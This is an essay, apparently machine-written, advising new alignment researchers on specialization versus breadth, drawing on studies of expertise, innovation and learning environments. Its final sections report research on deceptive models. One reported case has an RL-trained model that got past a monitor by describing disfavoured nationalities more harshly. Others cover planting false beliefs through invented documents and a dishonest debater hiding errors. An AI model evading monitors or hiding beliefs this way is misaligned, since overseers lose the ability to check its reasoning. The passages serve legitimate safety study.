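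Neel Nanda's career shows how quickly a specialist can become senior. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he was roughly the fourth member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which later grew to more than 25. He then joined Google DeepMind expecting to do his own research, but the team's lead stepped down a few months later and he took over "by accident", as he put it. At the time of the interview, he was 26, had no degree beyond his first, and had mentored about 50 people. He said such rapid seniority comes "in ways that are not actually that related to how good you are".

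He didn't quite choose a specialism and stick to it. Before joining Anthropic, he spent a year interning at three AI safety labs and didn't especially enjoy any of them. He also specialized in a field rather than a method, so his standing didn't fall when his team at DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority. Although he gives luck a lot of credit, he thinks people can make themselves luckier by meeting others and saying yes to unexpected offers when there is little to lose.

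Ngo recommends something close to early specialization, but only for research on AI governance. He tells newcomers to pick one topic and try to become an expert on it, and lists about two dozen that he thinks lack a world expert. He believes someone with no background could advance knowledge of one of them within six months, then branch out from there. For alignment research, he instead tells inexperienced researchers to find the best mentor they can, and warns that most research fails, including whole research directions. Early specialization therefore seems riskier in alignment, where a researcher can become the expert on a method that doesn't work, than in governance, where somebody will probably need expertise on a topic like datacentre inspections.

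One successful career can't show how much of early entry is strategy and how much is luck. To find out, somebody would have to list every small area that excited researchers in, say, 2021, and follow the people who entered each one. The *Shallow review* surveys don't follow individuals, so they can't answer this question.

A newcomer can look for an area with plenty of excitement and few people, as Nanda found in interpretability. But other newcomers can see the same opportunity, and in Jones's model they keep entering a promising area until it is no better than any other. People who enter before the promise is obvious have an advantage, but they also have a high chance of being wrong.

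How much that matters depends on how long it takes to try an area. Suppose that one small area in ten takes off (an invented figure) and that the graduate picks at random. If she spends two years in one area, she has a 10% chance of being early to one that takes off. If she spends six months in each of four areas, with the option of staying in one that starts to grow, her chance is about 34%. A specialist would object that nobody picks at random, and that someone who leaves after six months may miss growth that comes in the second year. Both are good reasons to choose carefully and be patient, but neither requires her to commit to one method before she has tried it.

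## The case for broad generalism

Advocates of broad generalism doubt that researchers should settle in one area, even after trying several. They expect alignment to keep producing problems that nobody trained for, and they think a researcher who knows several methods is more likely to have one that works.

### Epstein's argument

The best-known defence of breadth is *Range* (2019), by the journalist David Epstein. It opens with two athletes: Tiger Woods, who was swinging a golf club as a toddler, and Roger Federer, who played many sports before he concentrated on tennis. In The World's *The advantage of being a generalist* (2019), Epstein complains that people hear the Woods story and "extrapolate it to everything", when golf and chess are exceptions. His argument goes roughly like this:

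1. Early, narrow practice pays off where the rules are clear, the same patterns recur, and feedback is quick and accurate.
2. Most work isn't like that. The rules are unclear, patterns may not repeat, and feedback comes late or is wrong.
3. In work of that kind, people often have to use what they know in situations they haven't met before.
4. People who have trained on varied problems do this better than people who have trained on one kind.
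5. So in most fields, varied experience is a better preparation than an early start on one thing.

The first two steps depend on the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between "kind" and "wicked" learning environments. In the blog Commoncog's interpretation of the book, tennis is more wicked than golf, so trying other sports first didn't hold Federer back.

But Federer's story is as dramatic as Woods's, and two champions' stories don't show how many children tried several sports and never got good at any. Epstein also uses some studies of many athletes, which are better evidence.

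A generalist needs the fourth step most. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Epstein connected it to what psychologists call transfer, the use of a skill in a situation unlike the one where a person learned it. Research on transfer is mostly discouraging. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of whether chess, music or memory training makes people better at unrelated things such as mathematics. The gains were small, and close to zero in the best-controlled studies.

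Even when people have the right idea, they may not notice that it applies. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1980) gave people a puzzle about a tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their way, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About one person in ten finds it unaided. About three in ten found it when they had just read a story about a general who split up his army to reach a fortress by several roads, and most did once the experimenters hinted that the story might help.

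In later experiments, Gick and Holyoak found that people transferred the idea more often if they had compared two such stories and worked out what the stories had in common. This is probably the best experimental support for Epstein's fourth step, but it favours breadth that includes comparing the things learned. A graduate who learns probes in the spring and SAEs in the autumn may not connect them. She would do better to apply both to the same data and ask why their results differ.

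Alignment methods seem much closer to each other than chess is to mathematics, so a generalist can also reply that skills learned with one method should carry over to others. But this helps the specialist just as much, because her skills would carry over too.

### Joining ideas from different areas

Breadth may also help people come up with new ideas. According to the recombination theory of invention, every new idea combines existing ones. *Knowledge Specialization, Knowledge Brokerage and the Uneven Growth of Technology Domains* (Carnabuci and Bruggeman, 2009) gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press. It combined metallurgy, presses, ink, movable type and the alphabet, so somebody who knew only about ink couldn't have invented it.

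For a fixed amount of learning, breadth gives a researcher combinations of ideas that fewer people have tried. Suppose she knows ten ideas, which make 45 possible pairs. If all ten come from SAE research, dozens of other people know the same ten and may already have tried the promising pairs. If five come from SAE research and five from computer security, there are still 45 pairs, but 25 of them combine an idea from each field.

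Many of those pairs are untried because they are no good. *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* (Fleming, 2001) found from patent citations that new combinations are less useful on average but more variable, so they produce more failures and more breakthroughs. A field can benefit from this variability because everyone can use the breakthroughs and ignore the failures. But a graduate with two years has time for perhaps four serious projects, and she may need one to succeed to get her next job.

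Carnabuci and Bruggeman tested the theory on more than two million US patents from 1975 to 1999, sorted into just over 400 technologies. They measured how far each technology drew on closely related work and how fast its output grew from one five-year period to the next, which averaged 52%. Technologies that were one standard deviation more specialized at the start grew about 18 percentage points less over the next five years. But technologies grew faster while they were becoming more specialized, by about 4.5 points for each standard deviation. Once a technology was already quite narrow, further specialization slowed its growth. They argue that broad borrowing creates opportunities and specialization is the efficient way to use them.

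This is stronger evidence that a field needs breadth than that an individual researcher should learn many areas. A technology can draw on many areas because its inventors are broad or because specialists from different areas work on it and talk to each other, and Carnabuci and Bruggeman's data can't show which.

Some new ideas also come from studying one subject closely. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation*, Kaplan and Vakili (2015) used patent text to identify the patents that started new topics. Contrary to recombination theory, these tended to come from narrow searches, perhaps because spotting an anomaly requires knowing the subject well. Feature absorption in SAEs is that sort of discovery, since only someone who knew when a feature should activate would have found it odd when the feature didn't.

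### Outsiders with the right tool

InnoCentive, a website that grew out of the drug company Eli Lilly, offers prizes for solving companies' scientific problems, most of which the companies' own laboratories have failed to solve. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) examines 166 of these problems from 26 firms. Up to 80,000 people could see them, 993 sent in solutions, and the firms counted 49 of the problems as solved.

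The researchers then surveyed the entrants and received complete answers from 320, including 39 winners. Each rated the problem from 1 (inside their field of expertise) to 7 (outside it). After adjusting for who chose to enter and how many hours they worked, Jeppesen and Lakhani estimated that each point further from a person's field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. In one case, a firm and its outside advisers couldn't work out whether an abnormality in a research programme was a sign of toxicity. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods common in her field.

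The effect is small and not very robust, since it lost statistical significance when the researchers left out entries from teams. The average distance was 2.9, so most people weren't working very far from their own fields, and those who thought a problem was too foreign presumably never entered. The firms' specialists had also tried the problems first, which removed many of the ones that insiders are good at.

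People who listed fewer scientific interests were slightly more likely to win, which counts against generalism. The crystallographer was a specialist in a different subject from the people who were stuck. So the study supports showing a problem to specialists in many fields, but it gives the graduate little reason to specialize in several fields herself.

InnoCentive's problems also came with two or three pages of explanation and a clear test of success. A few alignment problems, such as detecting harmful requests in a given dataset, could be posted in that form, but finding out whether a model is deceiving us couldn't, because researchers don't agree on what would count as an answer. Generalists see this as a point in their favour, since someone has to define a problem before anyone can specialize in it. In the Gemini shutdown case, for example, the problem turned out to be an ambiguous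 prompt rather than the model's motives. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that outsiders could help to define problems as well as solve them, but they only had data on solving.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and research agendas

New researchers also have to guess which agendas will last. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting about 28,000 predictions from about 280 experts on politics and economics. The experts typically assigned probabilities to three outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position.

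Dan Gardner and Tetlock summarize the results in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011). The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. Experts who applied one big idea to everything, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, did worse than guessing. Those who used many ideas and were less sure of themselves, whom he called foxes, did better than guessing, and sometimes better than a simple rule that predicts more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than all the experts.

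Foxes were also more willing to change their minds. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's detailed review of Tetlock's book, reports that when events surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. At those rates, if the SAE results of 2025 should have cut a researcher's confidence in the method from 80% to 40%, a fox would have gone down to about 56% and a hedgehog only to 72%.

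This might well carry over to alignment. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007) described politics as a setting where people get no feedback or correction, and alignment researchers often wait a long time for either.

However, being a fox isn't the same as having studied many subjects. New Savanna's *"Foxes" are better at predicting the future than "hedgehogs"* (2019) quotes an Atlantic essay in which Epstein describes the better forecasters as "not vested in a single discipline". Tetlock measured a style of thinking, and Collins notes that experts were no more accurate inside their field than outside it. An SAE specialist can think like a fox by trying a linear probe first and accepting the result if the probe performs better.

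Foxes can also go wrong, by giving too many outcomes a high probability. Tetlock asked some experts to break a question, such as whether Canada would split up, into many detailed scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the foxes' added up to 2.09, because they could imagine how almost anything might happen. Their forecasts then became no better than the hedgehogs'. An open-minded graduate with a long list of alignment agendas could easily make the same mistake and conclude that each has a good chance of success.

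The graduate may be able to get a fox's judgment with less effort by asking several committed specialists who disagree with one another how likely each agenda is to work, then averaging their answers. Collins reports that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because the hedgehogs' extreme errors cancelled out.

General forecasting skill has done less well on AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, some with strong forecasting records and others with expertise in a subject, about risks to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. But the institute's post *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups expected too little progress on three tests of language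 models, and that the subject experts were less wrong. They had given the scores that models actually reached probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44%, while the skilled forecasters had given them 9%, 7% and 20%.

Also, good judgment about agendas may not be what produces results. In *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox* (Conversations with Tyler, 2020), Tetlock said that great achievements in science "often come from hedgehogs". He thinks most scientific projects fail and scientists need some "quasi-irrational persistence" to carry on. Someone who always judges an agenda's chances accurately may never stay with one long enough to make it work.

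### What alignment has borrowed

The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a more direct case for individual breadth in *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand* (2021). He thinks a person can specialize in poorly understood problems in general, by learning tools that are used in many fields and practising on hard problems from a variety of fields. If nobody yet knows what kind of problem alignment is, that may be safer than mastering a tool that turns out not to apply to it.

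Alignment research has borrowed a lot from other fields. RLHF turns scores into preferences using the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. AI control takes its main practice from computer security, where people assume that an adversary is trying to get past their safeguards and then have somebody try. Both have worked well enough for large AI companies to adopt them.

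Other ideas borrowed from outside the field have had mixed results or failed. In 1996, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a network to describe natural images with only a few units active at once, and it learned edge detectors like those in the visual cortex. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) apply much the same idea to language models. They have helped with exploration but worked less well than hoped for detecting harmful intent. Alignment researchers also borrowed from economics the idea of an agent that maximizes expected utility. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues tried to write a utility function for an agent that would neither resist being switched off nor try to cause it. None of the versions they examined met all their requirements.

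In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, a philosopher by training, called for social scientists to work on alignment. Some alignment proposals rely on people to judge an argument between two AI systems, and Irving and Askell wanted to test these proposals before the AI was good enough by having humans play the machines. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on experiments of this kind, which revealed a serious flaw in the proposal without needing advanced AI. A dishonest debater could build an argument so long that the honest debater couldn't find the mistake in it, despite knowing there was one.

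Irving and Askell wanted the field to recruit social scientists, though, which is different from asking machine learning researchers to become social scientists. The Bradley–Terry model had also been familiar in machine learning for years, so nobody working on RLHF had to study the history of statistics to find it. Borrowed ideas show that somebody in the field needs outside knowledge, but researchers could have learned most of these ideas from a colleague or a textbook.

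Borrowing an idea is also much easier than finding out whether it works. A newcomer could learn in a weekend why sparse coding might suit language models, but showing where it fell short took people who knew both sparse autoencoders and the simpler methods well.

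## The case for one deep skill on a broad base

The people who tested SAEs against simpler methods fit the description "T-shaped", meaning they have one deep skill on a broad base. In the 1980s, the consulting firm McKinsey used "T-shaped man" internally, for both women and men, when recruiting and training consultants. The writer David Guest popularized the idea in the 1990s. Tim Brown, as head of the design consultancy IDEO, recommended looking for T-shaped job applicants to build interdisciplinary teams.

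In this original sense, the bar of the T is mostly the ability to work with experts in other fields. A product designer doesn't have to do an engineer's job, but has to know enough about it to avoid designing something nobody can build. This is a claim about who makes a good colleague. Advocates of T-shaped research careers make the stronger claim that a T-shaped researcher will do better work than a specialist or a generalist.

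### A version that could be wrong

Almost any successful career looks T-shaped in hindsight, because nearly everyone is best at one thing and knows something about a few others. Specialists can cite Neel Nanda's years in interpretability, generalists can cite the three internships he did first, and advocates of the T can cite both. Management writers also call people with two deep skills "pi-shaped", after the letter π, so careers that don't fit the T get a label too. Because these descriptions can fit so many careers, they don't help the graduate decide how to spend her two years.

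A more useful version of the T-shaped claim would compare people who put in the same total effort. Suppose three equally able graduates have 24 months each. One spends them all on SAEs, another spends six months on each of four methods, and the third spends 16 months on SAEs and divides the other eight among four simpler methods. The claim is that the third will do the best research over the next five years, and it is wrong if either of the others does as well.

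The T-shaped graduate has an advantage only if broad and deep knowledge become useful at different speeds. A couple of months must be enough to judge whether a method suits a problem, while original results with it take a year or more. That is plausible in alignment, where a newcomer can learn to run a linear probe in days but may need much longer to learn when to distrust one. If the first months with a method were always more useful than the later ones, the graduate should keep moving to new methods, and if the reverse were true, they should specialize.

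No study seems to have made this comparison directly. *Balancing breadth and depth of expertise for innovation* (Boh, Evaristo and Ouderkirk, 2014) comes fairly close, using data on inventors at the manufacturer 3M. Breadth was associated with more inventions and depth with inventions that had more influence on their technical field, while the inventors who brought the company the most commercial value tended to have both. But inventors with both may have learned more overall than their colleagues, so the study doesn't show what they would have achieved by spending the same effort differently.

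### Mostly familiar, with something unusual

The best-known evidence for the T comes from studying papers rather than people. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi et al. (2013) examined the reference lists of 17.9 million papers from all fields of science. For every pair of works that a paper cited, they recorded which two journals the works came from. To see how often each pair of journals would appear together by chance, they created ten artificial versions of the literature by shuffling the citations at random, keeping the number and dates of each paper's citations the same. In 1980, for example, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* together with *Experientia* much more often than chance would predict, and with *Life Sciences* much less often.

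They called a paper highly conventional if its typical pair was more common than the typical pair in most other papers. They called it novel if at least a tenth of its pairs were rarer than chance. A paper could be both. A "hit" was a paper among the 5% most cited after eight years, so an average group would have 5 hits per 100 papers. For the 1990s, they found:

| Hits per 100 papers | Novel | Not novel |
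|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | 5.33 | 2.05 |

Papers that were both conventional and novel had the most impact, although fewer than 7% of papers were both. Impact was highest for papers more conventional than about nine in ten others. This looks a lot like a T-shaped set of skills, with mostly familiar knowledge and a little from elsewhere.

However, a specialist could get the unusual part from a co-author who specializes in something else. Half of the papers with three or more authors were novel, compared with 36% of those with one author, and the larger teams' papers were just as conventional. To work with such a co-author, the graduate would need the kind of breadth that McKinsey and IDEO wanted, enough to recognize a useful colleague and understand them.

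The pattern also depends on how researchers measure it. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, reproduced it with almost 38 million papers, but the best group had a smaller advantage, with 7.85 hits per 100 papers. That group's hit rate also fell from 9.08 in the 1960s to 7.37 in the 2000s.

Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019) raised a more serious problem in *Co-citations in context*. The original shuffle looks nothing like how scientists choose references, because it could replace a physics paper's reference with one from entomology or classical literature. Their applied physics data contained a single genetics reference, but after one such shuffle it contained 1,496 genetics references.

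When Bradley and colleagues shuffled references only within a field, the pattern no longer held consistently. Among papers from 1995, the top 1% most often came from conventional papers without novelty in immunology and metabolism, and from novel, less conventional papers in applied physics. The best group in applied physics also changed from year to year. In *New and atypical combinations*, Fontana, Iori and colleagues tested similar measures on 230,854 physics articles and found that the "atypical combination" measure overlaps with interdisciplinarity. The original pattern may therefore reflect work that combines distant fields. It is much weaker support for combining probes with SAEs, two methods that many of the same people already use.

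Working on a fast-moving topic may matter more than combining ideas in unusual ways. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) reports that being on a fast-moving topic raised a paper's chance of being among the most-cited quarter by more than ten percentage points, while an unusual position among existing ideas added only 1.6 to 3.4. Unusual combinations can also take much longer to influence a field than the two years the graduate has funding for. Evans and Wu found that atypical papers were nearly twice as likely to disrupt their field, but that this took ten years or longer.

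### Exploring first, then focusing

A T can also describe the order in which someone develops skills, with breadth first and then depth. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) tested something close to this in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*. They looked for hot streaks, which are runs of unusually successful works close together in a career, among 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. They measured success by auction prices for artists, IMDB ratings for directors, and citations over ten years for scientists.

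They then measured how varied each person's work was before and during the streak. For scientists, they sorted papers into topics according to which references the papers shared. If pᵢ is the share of a person's papers on topic i, and n is the number of papers, the measure is:

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n

A scientist with six papers on one topic scores 0 for topic diversity, and one with six papers on six topics scores 1. Two papers on each of three topics gives about 0.61. The chemist John Fenn scored 0.55 before his hot streak, when he worked on many topics. He scored 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on electrospray ionization, the work that won him a Nobel Prize.

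Fenn's career was typical. In all three groups, people's work was more varied before a streak and more focused once it began than it would have been if streaks started at random times. A move from exploring to focusing raised the chance that a streak would start by 20.5% for artists, 13.8% for directors and 19.2% for scientists. Exploring without then focusing, or focusing without first exploring, made a streak less likely than the baseline.

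These are relative increases. If a streak had a 10% chance of starting in a given period (an invented figure), a scientist who moved from exploring to focusing would have about a 12% chance. That increase is worth having, but whether a streak starts would still depend mostly on other factors.

It also isn't clear that the sequence causes the success. A Northwestern University news story, *What was really the secret behind Van Gogh's success* (2021), said that hot streaks "directly result from" exploring and then focusing, but the paper reports only an association. Someone who finds a good idea will usually keep working on it, so the focus may be partly a result of the discovery. Liu and colleagues allowed for career stage and the impact of a person's work, but it is hard to rule out this explanation with publication records. If it is right, exploring may still have helped people find the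 idea, but the graduate couldn't start a streak just by choosing a topic on schedule and sticking to it.

Liu and colleagues also found that scientists tended to work in smaller teams before a hot streak and in larger ones during it. The topic they ended up focusing on was less likely to be the latest, most cited or most popular of those they had tried. A researcher who has moved from probes to SAEs to model evaluations may therefore do well to go back to probes, even if the evaluations paper got more attention.

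### How much exploring is worth it

Exploring takes time that a researcher could spend producing something, but it improves her chance of finding work that suits her. Computer scientists study this trade-off with "bandit" problems, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must decide how long to test them before settling on one.

A simple version shows how the answer depends on the time available. Suppose the graduate's fit with an area can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A three-month trial shows her how good the fit is but produces nothing useful. After trying k areas, she spends the rest of her time in the best one. The average best fit is k/(k + 1), which is a half after one trial, two-thirds after two and three-quarters after three. With T months in total, her expected output is:

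(T − 3k) × k/(k + 1)

This gives the following results, in months of perfectly matched work:

| Time available | 1 area | 2 areas | 3 areas | 4 areas | 5 areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 0 | – |
| 2 years | 10.5 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 10 years | 58.5 | 76.0 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 87.5 |

A researcher with one year to work should pick one area, but she should try two if she has two years and five if she has ten. A better fit is worth more when she has longer to use it, which is also one explanation of why people who specialize late sometimes catch up. So anyone who expects AI systems to soon take over most alignment research has less reason to explore.

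The length of a trial matters as much as the length of the career. If a month were enough to judge an area, the best number of trials in two years would rise from two to four. The model leaves out anything she learns in one area that helps in the next, so its number of trials is probably too low for that reason. But it also assumes that a trial reveals her fit exactly, when three bad months could mean that the area is wrong for her, she chose a poor project, or she is still a beginner.

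### How newcomers to alignment do it

Nanda recommends short trials in his 2025 guide for new interpretability researchers. The first stage is broad and lasts at most a month, or about 200 working hours. The newcomer builds a small language model from scratch and learns a few core techniques, including linear probes and how to use, but not train, sparse autoencoders. In one exercise, she averages the model's activations on 32 happy prompts and on 32 sad ones, then subtracts the sad average from the happy one. She adds the difference to the model's activations as it generates text to see whether its answers become more cheerful.

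The next two to four weeks are for projects that last one to five days each. Nanda tells people to treat these as disposable. If they have learned nothing in two hours, they should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends they can drop the problem. They then move on to full projects, in sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint they stop by default and continue only if the project looks really promising, so a project becomes long only after they have chosen several times to continue it.

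The order follows how quickly people can learn each skill. A newcomer finds out within minutes whether her code runs, but may need months to find out whether her question was worth asking. Nanda therefore advises beginners not to worry much about research taste at first, and to borrow ideas from a mentor or extend an existing paper.

On this schedule, the graduate would finish the broad stages in about two months and have 22 months left. But she would have explored only one field. After a week with probes and a week with SAEs, she might know which she prefers, but not whether she would be happier designing evaluations. Nanda encourages readers to look at other areas too, including evaluations, AI control and scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to judge). He thinks the last two are neglected compared with interpretability.

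Fellowships offer longer trials in a wider range of fields. Participants in MATS, one of the best-known programmes, work full-time for several months with an experienced researcher, whom they usually meet every week, and write a paper. Nanda reports that people completely new to interpretability often publish at a leading conference after a few months in his group. Under the model above, someone with two years would have time for about two trials of this length.

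A mentor also makes a trial more informative, because someone with experience can often tell a bad area from a bad first attempt. Nanda thinks one of the most valuable things he does for his fellows is press them to change direction when a project isn't working. But applicants can only try areas where a program accepts them. If the graduate gets into an interpretability fellowship but is turned down for one on AI control, she learns very little about control from the rejection.

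### Sampling that never ends

The first months in a new area bring quick progress, so a researcher can easily keep switching areas for years and feel productive. *Scientists' bounded mobility on the epistemic landscape* (2023) covers millions of papers in six disciplines. In its data, scientists who explored extensively had no lasting increase in output, and their work had less impact.

The drawbacks of breadth may also appear late. In *Science Utopia?* (2026), a simulation in which language models play academic researchers, those who explored distant topics were at first more likely to stay active, but this reversed as their publication and funding results accumulated. Simulated academics are weak evidence about real ones, but the delay is plausible. Someone who spends two years sampling topics may not notice a problem until she applies for a job with four unfinished projects to show.

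Setting a date for choosing a specialty is an obvious precaution, but giving up all variety after that date would be a mistake, because how far people move between topics seems to matter as well as how often. Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, measured both in nearly 32 million papers from physics, chemistry and biomedicine. Earlier studies disagreed about whether changing topic helps, and many ignored distance, counting a move from statistics to machine learning the same as one from acoustics to lasers. Yang and colleagues found that scientists who often changed topic but stayed close to their earlier work did best, with up to 19% more citations per later paper.

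That may suit the graduate better than switching once from exploring to focusing. She could spend a year on probes for deception, then use sparse autoencoders on the same data, then test whether a monitor that reads the model's text catches deception that both methods miss. She would learn a new method at each step without starting over.

### A base that ages

Working knowledge goes out of date too. A broad base from early 2024 would have included SAEs as a likely breakthrough and very little about models that reason at length before they answer. Nanda warns that people who follow interpretability from a distance are often badly behind. Keeping up also takes time. A researcher who spends one working day a month on each of five other areas uses nearly a quarter of her working time.

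She can reduce this upkeep by choosing the base carefully. Experimental design and statistics need less upkeep than a list of current techniques. For the techniques, she may only need to remember what each is good for and look up the rest when she needs it.

Her deep skill will also need replacing at some point. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) compares academics' work before and after tenure. Among roughly 5,000 who started a new research agenda afterwards, papers on the new agenda had more impact than papers that continued the old one, even though the old agenda had produced their biggest successes before tenure. The figures leave out anyone who tried to start a new agenda and failed, but they suggest that even a successful specialism can run out of good questions, and that a researcher who has kept up with neighbouring areas will have a better idea of where to go next.

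## Whether alignment research teaches reliable lessons

A specialist expects years of practice to improve her judgment, and someone who samples several areas expects a few months in each to show which one suits her. Both rely on experience to teach them something true, but it doesn't always. In the early twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid very early. He felt patients' tongues and predicted that they would develop the disease. His predictions always came true because he was spreading typhoid from tongue to tongue on his hands. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) uses this story to introduce its theory of when people learn the right lessons from experience.

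### Kind and wicked environments

The theory distinguishes the learning setting, where a person picks up a lesson, from the target setting, where they apply it. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. In the paper's main example, a personnel manager learns from past hires how well a test predicts performance, then uses the test on new applicants. The alignment examples below aren't from the paper.

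| How the settings match | Personnel manager | Alignment researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly (kind) | The test predicts performance perfectly | A bug fix works every time the code runs |
| Apart from random error (kind) | The test predicts performance imperfectly | Repeated training runs give slightly different results |
| Lessons leave out part of the target (wicked) | Nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed | Researchers read about projects that worked, because few people publish failures |
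| Target is only part of what the lessons covered (wicked) | A local university lowers its standards, and strong candidates stop applying | New models stop telling crude lies, and only subtle ones are left to detect |
| The two overlap, but something distorts the lessons (wicked) | New hires get excellent mentors, so the test looks better than it is | A fashionable method attracts the best researchers, so it looks better than it is |
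| Nothing in common (wicked) | The manager judges applicants by their looks | A researcher judges a method by how striking its diagrams are |

Difficulty and delay don't make an environment wicked, though people often use the word for any work that is hard, unclear or slow. *Kind and Wicked* (2024), a blog post about software development, combines wicked environments with "wicked problems", a planning term for problems that nobody can define clearly. Chess is kind even though it is extremely hard. Feeling a tongue is easy, yet it taught the physician something false. A verdict that takes five years can still be accurate, though a researcher will get only about eight of them in a career.

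A small calculation shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that each project gives a researcher an estimate of how useful a method is, on a scale of 100 points. If s is the typical random error in one estimate, and b is a systematic error that all her projects share, the typical error in her average after n projects is:

√(b² + s²/n)

Suppose s is 20 points. With no systematic error, her average is typically off by 20 points after one project and by 4 after 25. A systematic error of 15 points raises those figures to 25 and about 15.5. Her average stabilizes equally in both cases, so she will probably feel equally sure of it.

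Alignment methods keep changing, but that does not by itself make the field wicked. Hogarth and colleagues point out that a changing environment can be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons. Someone who has watched several alignment methods come and go may have learned something about the next one, but from very few examples.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

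Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied people with impressive intuition, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about experts but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that skilled intuition requires an environment with stable links between the signs an expert can see and what happens next. The expert also needs a chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

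Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. An environment can be regular and still involve chance. Poker players improve with practice, even though good players lose plenty of hands.

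People learn little from experience in an irregular environment and learn the wrong lessons in a wicked one, but experts can feel confident in either. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he could predict how each would do. He still felt this after results from the officer school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

Kahneman and Klein also think that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not others. An auditor may be very good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. An alignment researcher may likewise have excellent intuition about one part of her work and poor intuition about another, so it makes more sense to apply the two conditions to particular kinds of work than to the whole field.

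### Four kinds of alignment work

Researchers learn fastest from interpretability tasks with a measurable answer. For example, they can train a probe to detect harmful requests and test it on unfamiliar data the same day. The score is only as accurate as the labels, but people mostly agree about which requests are harmful.

Deception is much harder to label, because the right label depends on what the model believes and wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model in a fictional scenario that encourages lying may only be playing a part. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so that it sincerely says something false. A probe with a near-perfect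 score on such examples might have learned to detect role-play rather than deception.

Even with good labels, researchers can't yet test the future models they want to know about. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on current models that stand in for the real goal. In one, researchers try to discover a hidden goal that others have trained into a model. The team thinks a proxy is good only if success on it would persuade them that they were closer to the real goal. Their own 2024 work on SAEs fell short of this standard because they relied on reconstruction accuracy and ran the more informative tests late.

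Researchers can also get too good at a proxy task. The DeepMind team's example is a lie detector that catches only models that openly write that they should lie. It would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the team's post, describes this as the risk that affects the whole approach, and *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a focus on metrics crowds out attempts to understand models. These are reasonable worries, but reconstruction accuracy was also a metric, and it was less informative than performance on proxy tasks. Lessons about procedure, such as trying simple methods first, will probably hold for later models, though the accuracy of a particular probe may not.

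In training experiments, feedback takes longer, from hours for a small model to weeks for a large one. The results show fairly clearly whether a model's behaviour has changed, but not why. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained by reinforcement learning to summarize loan applications for a second copy, which used the summaries to make decisions. Training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized explicit mentions of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to hide its reasons, or it might have picked up a habit of using harsher words for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the task was so narrow. If so, a training method that removed the habit might not work on a later model that did plan to hide its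 reasons.

Researchers sometimes try to avoid this uncertainty by giving a model a known belief. They train it on invented documents that present a false claim as true, hoping it will come to believe the claim. This works for some claims but fails for others, especially implausible ones, so the researchers still have to find out what the model believes. If they also train it to hide the belief, they can't check just by asking it. The broader lesson that models exploit gaps in a reward seems more reliable, since it has held for both game-playing systems and language models.

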